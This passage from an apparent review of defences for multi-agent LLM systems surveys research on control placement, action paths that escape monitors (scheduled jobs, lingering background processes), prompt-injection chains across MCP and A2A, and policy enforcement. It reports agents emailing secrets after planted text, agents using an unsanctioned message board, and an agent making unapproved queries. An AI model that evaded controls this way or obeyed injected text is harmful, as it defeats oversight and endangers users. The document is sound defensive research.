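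MESA helps most when each agent has information that the others lack. On programming tasks, where every agent received the same specification, it covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than random choice did. It ranks only messages between agents, so tool results and stored memory need other defences. In the invoice assistant, it would not rank the notes file, which was the most dangerous route in the invented tests. Because MESA scores each link separately, monitoring the top few links may still leave an attack path open.

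### Actions that never reach the control

The payment check works only if every payment passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines which of an agent's actions a control can check. It lists 15 action paths, or ways a model's decision can affect the outside world, such as calling a tool server over the network, starting a program, connecting directly to a website, and scheduling a job for later.

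They also identify eight options for placing a control, one of which is to have none. For each, they work out from the design which of the 15 paths it should check. The table leaves out paths whose result depends on how a company sets up its system.

| Position of the control | What it can inspect | Paths it should check |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| A gateway for tool calls sent over HTTP, the web's standard protocol | Contents of those calls | 1 |
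| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | Contents of those calls | 1, and prevents 1 more |
| A gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | Contents of those calls | 3, and prevents 1 more |
| The harness's own permission system | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| The harness's permissions plus an HTTP gateway | Both of the above | 5 |
| A policy program inside the harness | Argument values | 5 |
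| The operating system's kernel, which handles access to files and the network | File names, network addresses and processes | 13 |

Five paths escape every position except the kernel:

- A tool running inside the harness writes a file or opens a connection itself.
- The agent's code contacts a helper program on the same computer, which passes the request on.
- The agent submits a job to a scheduler, and the job runs later.
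- A background process keeps working after the tool call that started it has finished.
- A tool server sends a request back into the harness.

Even a kernel-level control may miss a scheduled job, because it has to be monitoring the right event when the job runs. If Payer in the invoice assistant can run scripts, a script could schedule a job that contacts the bank at midnight, and a gateway in front of the payment tool would never receive the request.

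Guardscope, the tool built on this analysis, works in two stages. The static stage reads a control's source code, predicts which paths the control can check, and names the file that supports each prediction. The empirical stage replays 15 fixed actions in a real deployment without calling a model, so every run is the same. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares that record with the control's log. It labels each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the control, such as a network block. Before each run, the control has to refuse one forbidden action, because actions would appear to bypass a control that had not finished starting up.

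Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, connected to the network directly or read credentials. The harness's permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls and none of the other actions. Toyoda and colleagues got the same result with the harness's permissions alone, so adding a gateway gave the control more information about each call but did not let it check any more actions.

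ActPlane, the kernel control the team tested, also checked seven of the 15 actions, but not the same seven as the harness's permissions. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message. A control in the kernel can check almost everything, but ActPlane intercepts only some of the relevant events. On these results, ActPlane and the harness's permissions together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the team did not run that combination.

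The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs. The tests show whether a control checked an action, not whether it decided correctly. Toyoda and colleagues tested single agents and argue that the same analysis applies to each agent in a larger system.

A control in the kernel covers more paths than one placed anywhere else, but it receives the least useful information about each action. It could detect that Payer had connected to the bank, but not which account number the request contained. The payment tool should therefore check the account number, because it receives the whole request, and the network should block every other connection from Payer to the bank.

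No list of paths is certain to be complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated over an unsanctioned message board. A hidden channel between the invoice assistant's agents would not defeat the payment check, because the program examines the account number however it reached Payer, but a hidden route from Payer to the bank would. The company can reduce that risk by giving the bank password only to the checking program, so that requests from anywhere else fail. Zhan and colleagues did something similar in the smart home, where the agents never held the passwords for the devices. Across 161 runs, all 1,870 changes to the lamps matched a command that their gateway had approved, and none of the 704 commands it held back reached a lamp.

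## Restricting messages between agents

The payment check guards one tool call, but some attacks cause harm through a message alone. For example, a leak to the contractor that runs Ledger is complete as soon as Planner's message arrives, with no later tool call to check. A defender can therefore add controls that act on messages before delivery.

### Six kinds of restriction

| Control | What it does | What it stops | What still gets through |
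|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted pairs | Delivers a message only if this sender may write to this receiver | Reader sending a task straight to Payer | The same task when Planner passes it on |
| Fixed formats | Reject messages that do not fit a template, such as invoice number, supplier and amount | A false error message written as prose | A false value in a permitted field |
| Signatures | Let the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it | An outsider rewriting Ledger's reply | A false number that Ledger itself sends |
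| Provenance labels | Record where a message or value came from | Payer mistaking a number from the mail for one from the supplier's record | A number that loses its label when a model rewrites the text |
| Cleaning at boundaries | Removes or holds back text that looks like an instruction | Commands that the filter recognises | New wording, or a false number with no command beside it |
| Limits on requests | Restrict what one agent may ask another to do | Planner asking Ledger to change a supplier's record | Planner asking for a payment with the fraudster's details |

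A list of permitted pairs does not block any of the three routes to the payment, because those routes use only links that the assistant needs. It helps against attacks that create a new connection, such as sending a task to an impostor posing as Ledger.

Fixed formats help more against false status reports. If the file-reading agent in the hijacking attack could return only a code such as "could not open", the suggestion to run the file could not reach the orchestrator. The attacker could still influence which agent runs next by sending a file that really won't open. Fixed formats also lose much of their value if they include a free-text field, which Reader might need in order to pass on a supplier's letter.

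The simplest message format leaves out the account number. Reader would send Planner only the invoice number, supplier and amount, and Payer would take the account number from the supplier's record. This blocks any account number from Reader on the routes through Planner and Ledger, unless someone can hide it in another field. The number could still pass through the notes file unless the company applies the same format to everything Reader writes there.

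Software outside the model has to track provenance labels, because a model that summarises an email may drop a label or attach it to the wrong value. The software cannot determine which inputs shaped a sentence, so the cautious choice is to label everything Reader writes as coming from the mail. If Planner's output inherits that label, almost everything in the system soon carries it. Putting the account number in a separate field reduces the problem because it can then carry its own label, though a label has no effect until a check acts on it.

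### How Maris checks a message

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these restrictions in one system to enforce privacy rules, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, on messages and tool calls. The system works with AG2 (formerly AutoGen) and LangGraph, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

Maris needs some preparation before the agents run. An LLM reads the agents' descriptions and the overall task, then drafts the types of message each agent may send, with named fields. For Reader, one type might be "invoice details", with fields for the invoice, supplier, amount and account number. Maris takes the equivalent information about tools directly from the code. Developers then write the policies in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for rules about who did what and when. Its statements use predicates, which are named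 relations between values. One policy for the invoice assistant might be:

NOT send_invoice_details(from, "Contractor", invoice, supplier, amount, account)

This forbids all agents from sending the contractor a message of this type. "From" stands for any sender, and the last four names stand for any values in those fields.

Once the agents are running, Maris takes these steps:

1. The agent writes its message or tool call as structured data. Maris checks that this agent may use this type of action and that every field is present and has the right type. If not, it returns the error and the agent tries again, up to a set limit.
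2. The monitor intercepts the action before it takes effect. In a group chat, it makes a separate check for each recipient.
3. A parser turns the action into predicates. If Reader sends Planner details of three invoices, the parser writes three predicates, each naming Reader as sender and Planner as receiver.
4. A program called MonPoly tests the new predicates against the policies. For rules about timing, it also uses the history of earlier actions.
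5. Maris delivers the message, delivers it with some fields masked, delivers it and logs a warning, or blocks it. It adds every action it allows to the history.

The same message can therefore reach one agent and not another. In one of the test systems, a policy lets patients' phone numbers reach the agent that contacts patients but not the epidemiologist agent. Another policy allows messages to patients only if there was a patient query in the previous hour.

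The logic is hard to write by hand, so Cui and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to draft policies from ordinary sentences. It wrote ten versions of each of two rules. All 20 had valid syntax and caught the planted violations, but one also blocked legitimate work because it was missing quotation marks. Two rules are a small sample, and Cui and colleagues recommend that a developer review the drafts.

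The main tests used three multi-agent systems: one that finds patients and texts them, one that explains supply-chain decisions and one that books travel. Each had 20 tasks, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. In the passive attacks, a compromised agent, tool, model or user recorded the information it received. In the active ones, it also asked for sensitive data with one of four injection templates from the AgentDojo benchmark. The tests also changed the times of earlier events to see whether Maris enforced deadlines and user consent.

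Cui and colleagues report that Maris cut the attack success rate to zero for both kinds of attack, kept the task success rate high, and added 4.87 percent to the running time on average. The tests counted an attack as successful only if it broke a written policy, and Maris is designed to block such actions, so the zero rate is not very surprising. The tests show that the enforcement works, but they don't show that developers will write every policy they need.

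A policy on one field may also miss the same information in another. If a message has a free-text comment field, a compromised agent could put the account number there, and a check that the comment is text would accept it. Maris's logic refers to specific fields, so the message types matter as much as the policies.

Maris also checks tool calls, so it could cover the notes file if Reader writes to it through a tool with separate fields. A script that writes to the file directly would avoid the check. Cui and colleagues built another version for agents that communicate over a network. It checks outgoing messages before they leave and incoming ones before the agent acts on them, which would suit a company whose contractor runs Ledger.

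### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a receiver check where a message came from. The sender's software calculates it from the text and a private key that only the sender should hold, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a character, the check fails. Signing would defeat the interception attacks on messages between agents, even where an outside gateway decrypts the messages, as long as the gateway does not hold the signing key. An attacker could still resend an old signed message, so each message also needs a serial number or an expiry time.

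The signature shows that someone with Ledger's key sent exactly this text. It would still be valid if an attacker had broken into the contractor's systems and was using the key. Reader's messages are a more common problem because no one needs to steal a key. If Reader copies a false account number from an email, its software signs the message as usual, and the signature is valid. Ledger could also be working correctly and sign a wrong number because someone had entered it wrongly in the supplier's record.

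The same limit applies to credentials for Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes attacks from an agent with a valid A2A credential. The channel delivered the attacker's text without changing or annotating it, so the outcome depended on the receiving agent's security policy.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a malicious agent that uses an established A2A session to hide instructions among ordinary requests and responses. A2A lets agents remember recent interactions, and the attack exploits this. Signing each message would not help, because the malicious agent is a legitimate participant and could sign its own messages.

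Signatures can also cover an agent's description of itself. In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists what it can do and where to reach it. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* notes that version 0.3 added the option of signing these cards. A signed card makes Ledger harder to impersonate, but it does not show that the real Ledger behaves as its card describes.

### Four defences against 14 attacks

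*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, September 2026) tests signatures alongside three other defences. The test system used six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy defined 14 attack vectors, each a different way of getting an instruction into the system. Three went through the user's input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents and three through the orchestrator's coordination of the work.

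The researchers wrote 50 attack texts for each vector, 700 in all, and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The baseline system's only protection was the instructions in the agents' prompts. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. For each vector, the researchers reported the highest success rate among the three models, so the baseline rates overstate the risk for a typical model.

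The first defence signs each message and attaches a record of the originating agent, the task and the earlier contributors. The second cleans messages at every agent's boundary by checking their structure and length and using a small classifier to look for instructions. The third uses rules that the agents can't change to limit each agent to the tools its role needs. The fourth compares traffic with a graph of expected communication and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

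The table gives attack success rates with each defence added to the baseline separately. The last column averages the categories, weighted by the number of vectors in each. This weighting reproduces the paper's baseline of 31.2 percent.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All 14 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
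| Signatures and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tool access by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring of traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Cleaning had the largest effect of any single defence because it worked best against attacks through tool outputs, the most successful category. Signatures did nothing against these attacks, since the malicious document reached the retrieval agent from outside, before any agent had signed anything. Restricting tools had the smallest overall effect. Paul and Nandy report that it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but agents could still misuse the tools they were allowed.

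Paul and Nandy report an attack success rate of 4.2 percent for all four defences together, but the category rates in the table average 3.2 percent. The difference is small compared with the fall from 31.2 percent. Two other results are harder to explain. First, they credit signatures with stopping three of the four kinds of attack between agents. The fourth, which floods the receiver with long messages, succeeded 28 percent of the time in the baseline. If signatures had no effect on it, the category average could not be below 7 percent, yet the reported figure is 2.8 percent. Second, cleaning made no difference to the same category, although it checks every message between agents and limits its length.

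The larger problem is that signatures probably would not stop a misled agent, for the reasons above. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions cannot forge valid signatures, but in one of their attacks, a compromised agent puts the instructions in its own output, which it would sign normally. The provenance record may have contributed to the result, or the test may have inserted messages without signatures. Either way, 2.8 percent is a poor guide to what signatures alone would achieve.

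The test also favoured the defences, because Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks against all four. They had rewritten attack texts that failed in early rounds until the texts got past the prompts, but they did not adapt them to the defences, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better. All three models date from 2024, and the result for one six-agent system may not hold for larger ones.

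They also did not measure how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed. They report that the defense adds 225 milliseconds, or 4.7 percent, to a workflow with 15 messages. The cleaning classifier wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless messages. If it checks each of the 15 messages once and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one in about 30 percent of ordinary runs (1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 0.295). A company would need to know whether flagging a message delays the task, loses some information or stops the work.

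### Instructions that pass between protocols

Many systems use A2A between agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between agents and tools. In AI Central's example, a support agent uses MCP to look up a customer's history, then uses A2A to hand the case to a billing agent that can issue refunds. If a malicious instruction gets in through the history lookup, the billing agent may receive it as a request from the support agent.

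The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting". *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, describes three forms. An attacker may enter through MCP and gain privileges through A2A, pose as an agent in A2A to reach tools through MCP, or plant text in one protocol that changes behaviour in the other.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a fuller sequence. An agent reads a planted instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and interacts with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The document reports no test of this sequence. It does report tests of a scanner for flaws in MCP servers, but only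 on systems built for those tests.

In October, news reports said that Mohiuddin had demonstrated such attacks on real products. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, the affected systems had links to Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. The receiving agent carried out commands that it might have refused if the attacker had sent them directly.

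The published records of the flaws cover less than this. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), which Google filed in July, credits Mohiuddin with finding the flaw and rates its severity 8.0 out of 10. Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases and other services, followed web redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker or a malicious prompt could make it send requests to a company's internal network. The record lists no known exploitation. It supports the last step of the attack, where a tool does something harmful, but gives no evidence about the earlier hand-offs because it does not mention one agent passing an instruction to another.

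Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reports that Google fixed the flaw in version 1.5.0. The Rapid7 flaw was much less serious, with a severity score of 2.7 out of 10. It let an attacker insert data into a database-style query in a record-export tool. Neither news report includes a success rate or number of trials for the complete chains.

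According to the first of these news reports, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. That fairly describes how the attack starts, and the rest closely resembles the delegated-authority path that Yang and colleagues had already identified. Mohiuddin's term is more useful as a warning about defences. A company can check that only approved agents connect through A2A and only approved tools through MCP, yet never check whether a request that arrived through one should lead to an action through the other.

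Google's repair did not depend on settling this question. According to the same report, the toolbox now limits the network addresses it will contact, which protects the internal services regardless of which agent passed on the request. Antipov recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions.

Separate authorisation is harder when the credential, or token, that reaches the final system no longer identifies the user. Trent (2026) describes this problem in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* as "whose token is it?" A token issued for the user's task would let the payment service refuse requests outside that task. However, if the user asked to "pay what is due this week", the task would still cover a fraudulent invoice from a supplier the company really owes.

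## Checking tool calls against policies written from test failures

To catch such an invoice, the company needs to check the payment itself. The best place to do this is the payment tool, because all three routes end there and the request contains an amount and an account number. A program can compare those values with other records much more easily than it could compare a paragraph of prose. A refusal at this point also leaves nothing to undo, because no money has moved yet.

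### Why the check should not look for attacks

A model may fail to notice an attack even with a warning. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini some classified files and an email tool, and told it not to leak secrets. One document it had to summarise contained planted text about a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. The team then enforced secrecy rules outside the model, in three configurations. Nothing leaked in five trials of each, and the agent still sent an ordinary internal report every time. The test is small, but the rules' decisions would not depend on how convincing the planted text was.

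Some attacks also contain nothing suspicious. A false invoice can be an ordinary invoice with the wrong account number, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch it.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, propose checking what each piece of outside content may determine. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should determine the body of the email but never the recipient. A check that gives one verdict on the whole call must either block the task or let the page redirect the email. Similarly, an invoice may supply the amount due to Payer, but it should not be the only source of the account number.

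### How ActGov writes and tests its rules

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn test failures into checks of this kind. Before deployment, a model drafts rules and a solver looks for gaps in them. While the agent runs, a program applies the finished rules to every tool call.

The drafting model starts from the tools' specifications, which describe what each tool can do and how risky it is. Recordings of ordinary tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and recordings of successful attacks reveal missing conditions. Its instructions let the model use evidence from an attack to remove or narrow a permission, but never to grant one. This precaution is sensible because the attacker wrote part of that recording. The instructions also forbid writing a rule for a single test case, since such a rule would stop little besides the recorded attack.

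The rules refer only to a record, never to raw text. The record is a fixed set of fields, each with a short list of possible values. ActGov fills in these fields in three ways.

| Level | How the field gets its value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A program reads it from the call or the history | Whether the user's task permits this tool |
| Bounded semantic | Usually a model chooses from a fixed list | Whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content |
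| Composed | A program combines other fields | Whether a recipient found by an earlier tool call still fits the task |

Some rules limit each task to the tools and resources it needs. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out in response to planted instructions. The rest cover doubtful cases, for example by requiring a person to approve an action when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

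The solver, Z3, can determine whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical statements. ActGov uses it to search for a case that the rules permit but a stated security property forbids:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a possible record, v is the verdict on it, P stands for the rules and A for the security property. Domain(r) means that every field has a permitted value. If Z3 finds such a case, the drafting model has to revise the rules. Once Z3 finds none for any of the properties, administrators review the rules and freeze them. Z3 is not used while the agent runs, so it adds no delay.

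### ActGov's results

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks where the agent often has to learn from outside content whom to contact or what to change. Both benchmarks test single agents. For each benchmark, GPT-5.5 drafted rules over ten rounds with human review, using half of the attack cases. The table shows results on the other half, without and with ActGov. An attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's specific goal.

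| Agent's model | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

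Few of these attacks worked even without a defence. On AgentDyn, between 10 and 31 of 280 attempts succeeded, and ActGov reduced this to one or two. Utility on ordinary tasks fell by between zero and about 17 percentage points. The AgentDyn utility figures are consistent with testing on all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks, so the drafting model had probably already seen some of them, which would favour ActGov.

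Other defences did much worse on AgentDyn. CaMeL and ACE, which settle the agent's plan before it reads outside content, completed none of the ordinary tasks. Progent, which uses a model to generate permissions for each request, completed between 3 and 22 percent. On AgentDojo, however, Progent with DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 81.6 percent of ordinary tasks, more than ActGov did, and let through 0.8 percent of attacks.

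The drafting model affected utility much more than security. In a version with five rounds and no human review, attack success stayed at or below 0.7 percent whichever model drafted the rules. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, it completed 53.3 percent of ordinary AgentDyn tasks under rules drafted by the same model, but only 28.3 and 31.7 percent under rules from the other two drafting models.

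The rules also transferred badly between benchmarks. The AgentDojo rules let the agent complete 10.0 percent of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, and the AgentDyn rules let it complete 22.4 percent on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded in either test, mainly because the rules blocked so much unfamiliar work. Several of the 19 published rules cover narrow situations, such as reading a bank balance after a payment, which may partly explain the poor transfer. A company should therefore draft rules from recordings of its own tasks.

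### A payment rule for the invoice assistant

In the invented tests of the invoice assistant, the notes file was the most dangerous route. In one recorded test, Reader saved the fraudster's account number to the file, Payer read it, and the payment tool received it. The protected rule, or security property, is that no payment goes to an account number that came only from incoming mail.

Suppose the record for a payment has four fields. One shows whether Payer got the number from the notes file, Planner or Ledger. The other three are yes-or-no fields for whether the number appears in the supplier's record, the user's request and the mail. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records.

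A drafting model that reacts only to the failed test might write a notes-file rule, which refuses any number that Payer took from the notes file. The solver would quickly find a counterexample in which Payer makes a payment using a number that it got from Planner and that appears only in the mail. The rule allows this payment, which matches the Planner route, but the property forbids it.

The model might then write a record-only rule, which allows a payment only if the account number matches the supplier's record. The solver finds no counterexample. The recordings of ordinary work include a user who asks the assistant to pay a carpenter hired that morning and gives the account number in the request. The company has no record for the carpenter yet, so the rule blocks the payment. The solver can't detect this mistake because the property describes only what must never happen.

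The next draft is an origin rule. It allows the payment if the number appears in the supplier's record or the user's original request, and blocks it otherwise.

| Where the account number appears | How Payer got it | Notes-file rule | Record-only rule | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in an email | Notes file | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only in an email | Planner | **Allow** | Refuse | Refuse |
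| In an email and the supplier's record | Notes file | **Refuse** | Allow | Allow |
| Only in the user's request | Planner | Allow | **Refuse** | Allow |
| Nowhere, because a model invented it | Planner | **Allow** | Refuse | Refuse |

The bold entries are mistakes. A program can fill in the fields that the origin rule uses by comparing digits, without asking a model. It has to read the stored copy of the user's request, since Planner's version could contain a number from an email. It also has to use the record of the supplier being paid. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a stricter form of this idea, in which a policy can tie an argument to a named field in a named tool's output.

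*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a similar rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a single agent running on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. The agent could pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. Attack success fell from 46.5 percent to zero over 288 attacked runs, and benign utility fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the fall in utility could be due to chance. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone in the transaction history instead. The policy allowed this, although the user had not asked for it.

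The rule also refused a legitimate payment. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appeared only in that file. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives almost the same case as an example of a payment to allow, partly because the file contains a plain bill with no instructions to the agent. That reasoning is safer for a user's own file than for an email, because a fraudster can also email a plain bill.

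If an account number appears only in the mail, the invoice assistant may be unable to tell an honest new supplier from a fraudster. The origin rule could therefore hold such payments until a person confirms them through another channel. That person should approve the exact account number and amount. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why, using an agent that sends replies. If an approval covers the next use of the sending tool regardless of its arguments, a planted instruction can use up the approval before the agent sends the intended reply.

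Ordinary recordings are also useful for finding bad rules before deployment. In the work of Yu and colleagues, a model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the lookups needed for authentication. About 37 percent of the rules it drafted for an airline's customer service had structural faults that a program could detect without running the rules. Another rule had no such fault, but the team replayed recordings of successful runs and found that it would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls.

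### Rules about influence across agents

The payment rule compares a few values, but other rules depend on what happened earlier in the run, perhaps in another agent. FORGE, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph. An edge means that one event may have influenced another, even in a different agent. Maris instead keeps a history of earlier actions.

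Before an action runs, FORGE follows the edges backwards to everything that could have influenced it. It then applies rules written in Datalog, a language for statements of the form "this holds if all of these hold". A simplified version of one policy has these rules:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a)    :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
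```

Under the `Tainted` rules, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Taint passes through any number of agents, so an email taints Reader's summary, then Planner's task, then Payer's call. The `Deny` rule blocks a tainted action that sends something out (a sink) only if the destination is not anchored, meaning that it does not appear in the user's request or a trusted record. For payments, this rule is very close to the origin rule. It does not refuse every tainted payment because invoices arrive by email, so doing that would stop almost all the company's payments.

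Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo and a GPT-4o agent to compare this policy with an older one that refuses consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. Both kept attack success below 1 percent, but the agent completed 62.5 percent of ordinary tasks under the anchoring policy and 33.2 percent under the older one. The agent received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduced attack success from 25.2 to 14.1 percent.

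The multi-agent test of FORGE used MALADE, a system in which five GPT-4.1 agents investigate whether drugs cause or prevent particular health problems. One agent may query a US government database of drug labels, but only after a supervisor approves it in the current session. Without FORGE, the agent made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials, even though nobody attacked the system. With FORGE, it made none. The monitor blocked 40 attempts and explained what was missing, and the agent then got approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The test shows that FORGE can enforce a procedure across agents, but it is weak evidence about fraud.

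FORGE's protection depends on a complete graph. If the graph missed the influence that passes through the invoice assistant's notes file, Payer's call might not count as tainted, and then the `Deny` rule would not apply even though the account number came from an email. For payments, the company could avoid this by dropping the `Tainted` condition and checking the account number every time.

### Permissions that shrink with each hand-off

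*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, to agents. An agent must request a signed token for each tool call, and a gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must also appear in trusted context, such as the user's task.

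An agent can pass part of its permission to another agent in the same session as a new token for the same action and resource. The new token cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original, and each hand-off reduces the number of further hand-offs allowed. For example, if Planner has a token for three payments, it could give Payer a token for one, which Payer could not turn into two. The gateway checks every token in the chain, so withdrawing Planner's token also disables Payer's. This solves the earlier problem of an agent keeping its inherited permissions after the company removes its compromised parent.

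Because the resource stays the same, Planner could not turn a token for all bank transfers into a token for one supplier. The chain also proves only who passed on the permission. Payer could have a valid token and still use a false account number, so AgentCap needs the separate check on the recipient.

AgentCap's trust scores could also help an attacker. Each agent's score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent after every refusal or other anomaly. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold at which the agent loses all its permissions. A fraudster might therefore stop the company's payments by sending several invoices that the check is certain to refuse.

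AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in another session, in small scenarios that the team built to test the mechanism. The larger tests used single agents, as in this comparison of AgentDojo results.

| System | Agent's model | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
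| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o, with the user's request repeated | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| AgentCap, Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| AgentCap, Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points |

The table does not show which system is best, because the test set-ups differ. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 25.2 percent of the time in FORGE's tests and 45.6 percent in AgentCap's. Suresh and Gao also wrote their policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks, which probably helped utility, and ran each test only once. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for single agents, AgentCap cut attack success from 23.2 to 8.6 percent with GPT-4o and from 12.0 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. Benign utility fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively.

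Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o only needed the agent to write something in its answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a value from a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted.

### Missing rules and wrong records

Even when enforcement is perfect, the policy may be incomplete, and "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule" (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026, *Agenra*). In the paper's example, an agent should send Alice the public part of a private report, once. A policy that checks the address, the number of sends and whether the text is public would still let the agent send her unrelated public text. The team added a rule that the text must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. The agent could still send an attacker's text if it ran that text through the same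 tool, so the policy also needed a rule about the tool's input.

FORGE had a similar gap in a travel task. The user wanted the highest-rated hotel below a certain price, and the attacker wanted the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. No rule checked prices or ratings, so in a few runs the attacker's booking went through.

The invoice assistant's origin rule doesn't limit repeated payments to a genuine supplier. Agenra can limit how often a permission applies, and it counts failed attempts, so a retry can't send the money again. But these limits make it risky to change the policy later. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to Birch and the next allows one to Ash. The company then widens the Birch permission to cover either supplier. If Payer pays Ash first, that uses up the widened permission, so Payer can pay Ash again but can't pay Birch. Shivakumar and colleagues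 wrote a checker for this kind of mistake and tested it on 51 policy changes of their own. It approved all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that broke one.

The records can also be wrong. ActGov's solver proves that the rules respect the stated properties for every possible record, but it cannot prove that a record describes the call correctly. A model fills in some of the most important fields, including the origin of an argument. The monitor built by Fan and colleagues blocked every attack and completed every task in its diagnostic tests when it received correct origins. When software had to infer the origins for 20 real tools, it got 77.4 percent right and identified an argument's role correctly 87.1 percent of the time. An attacker might also write text to mislead the model that fills in the record. The payment rule avoids this risk by comparing digits, but a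 rule about whether an email matches the user's wishes could not avoid it that way. None of these checks helps if the action can reach the outside world by another path.

FORGE's explanations helped the MALADE agent get the approval it lacked, but refusals can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) shows this with an agent that learns from a refusal that a protected file exists and then reports the file's existence in an email.

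## Monitors built from recorded attacks

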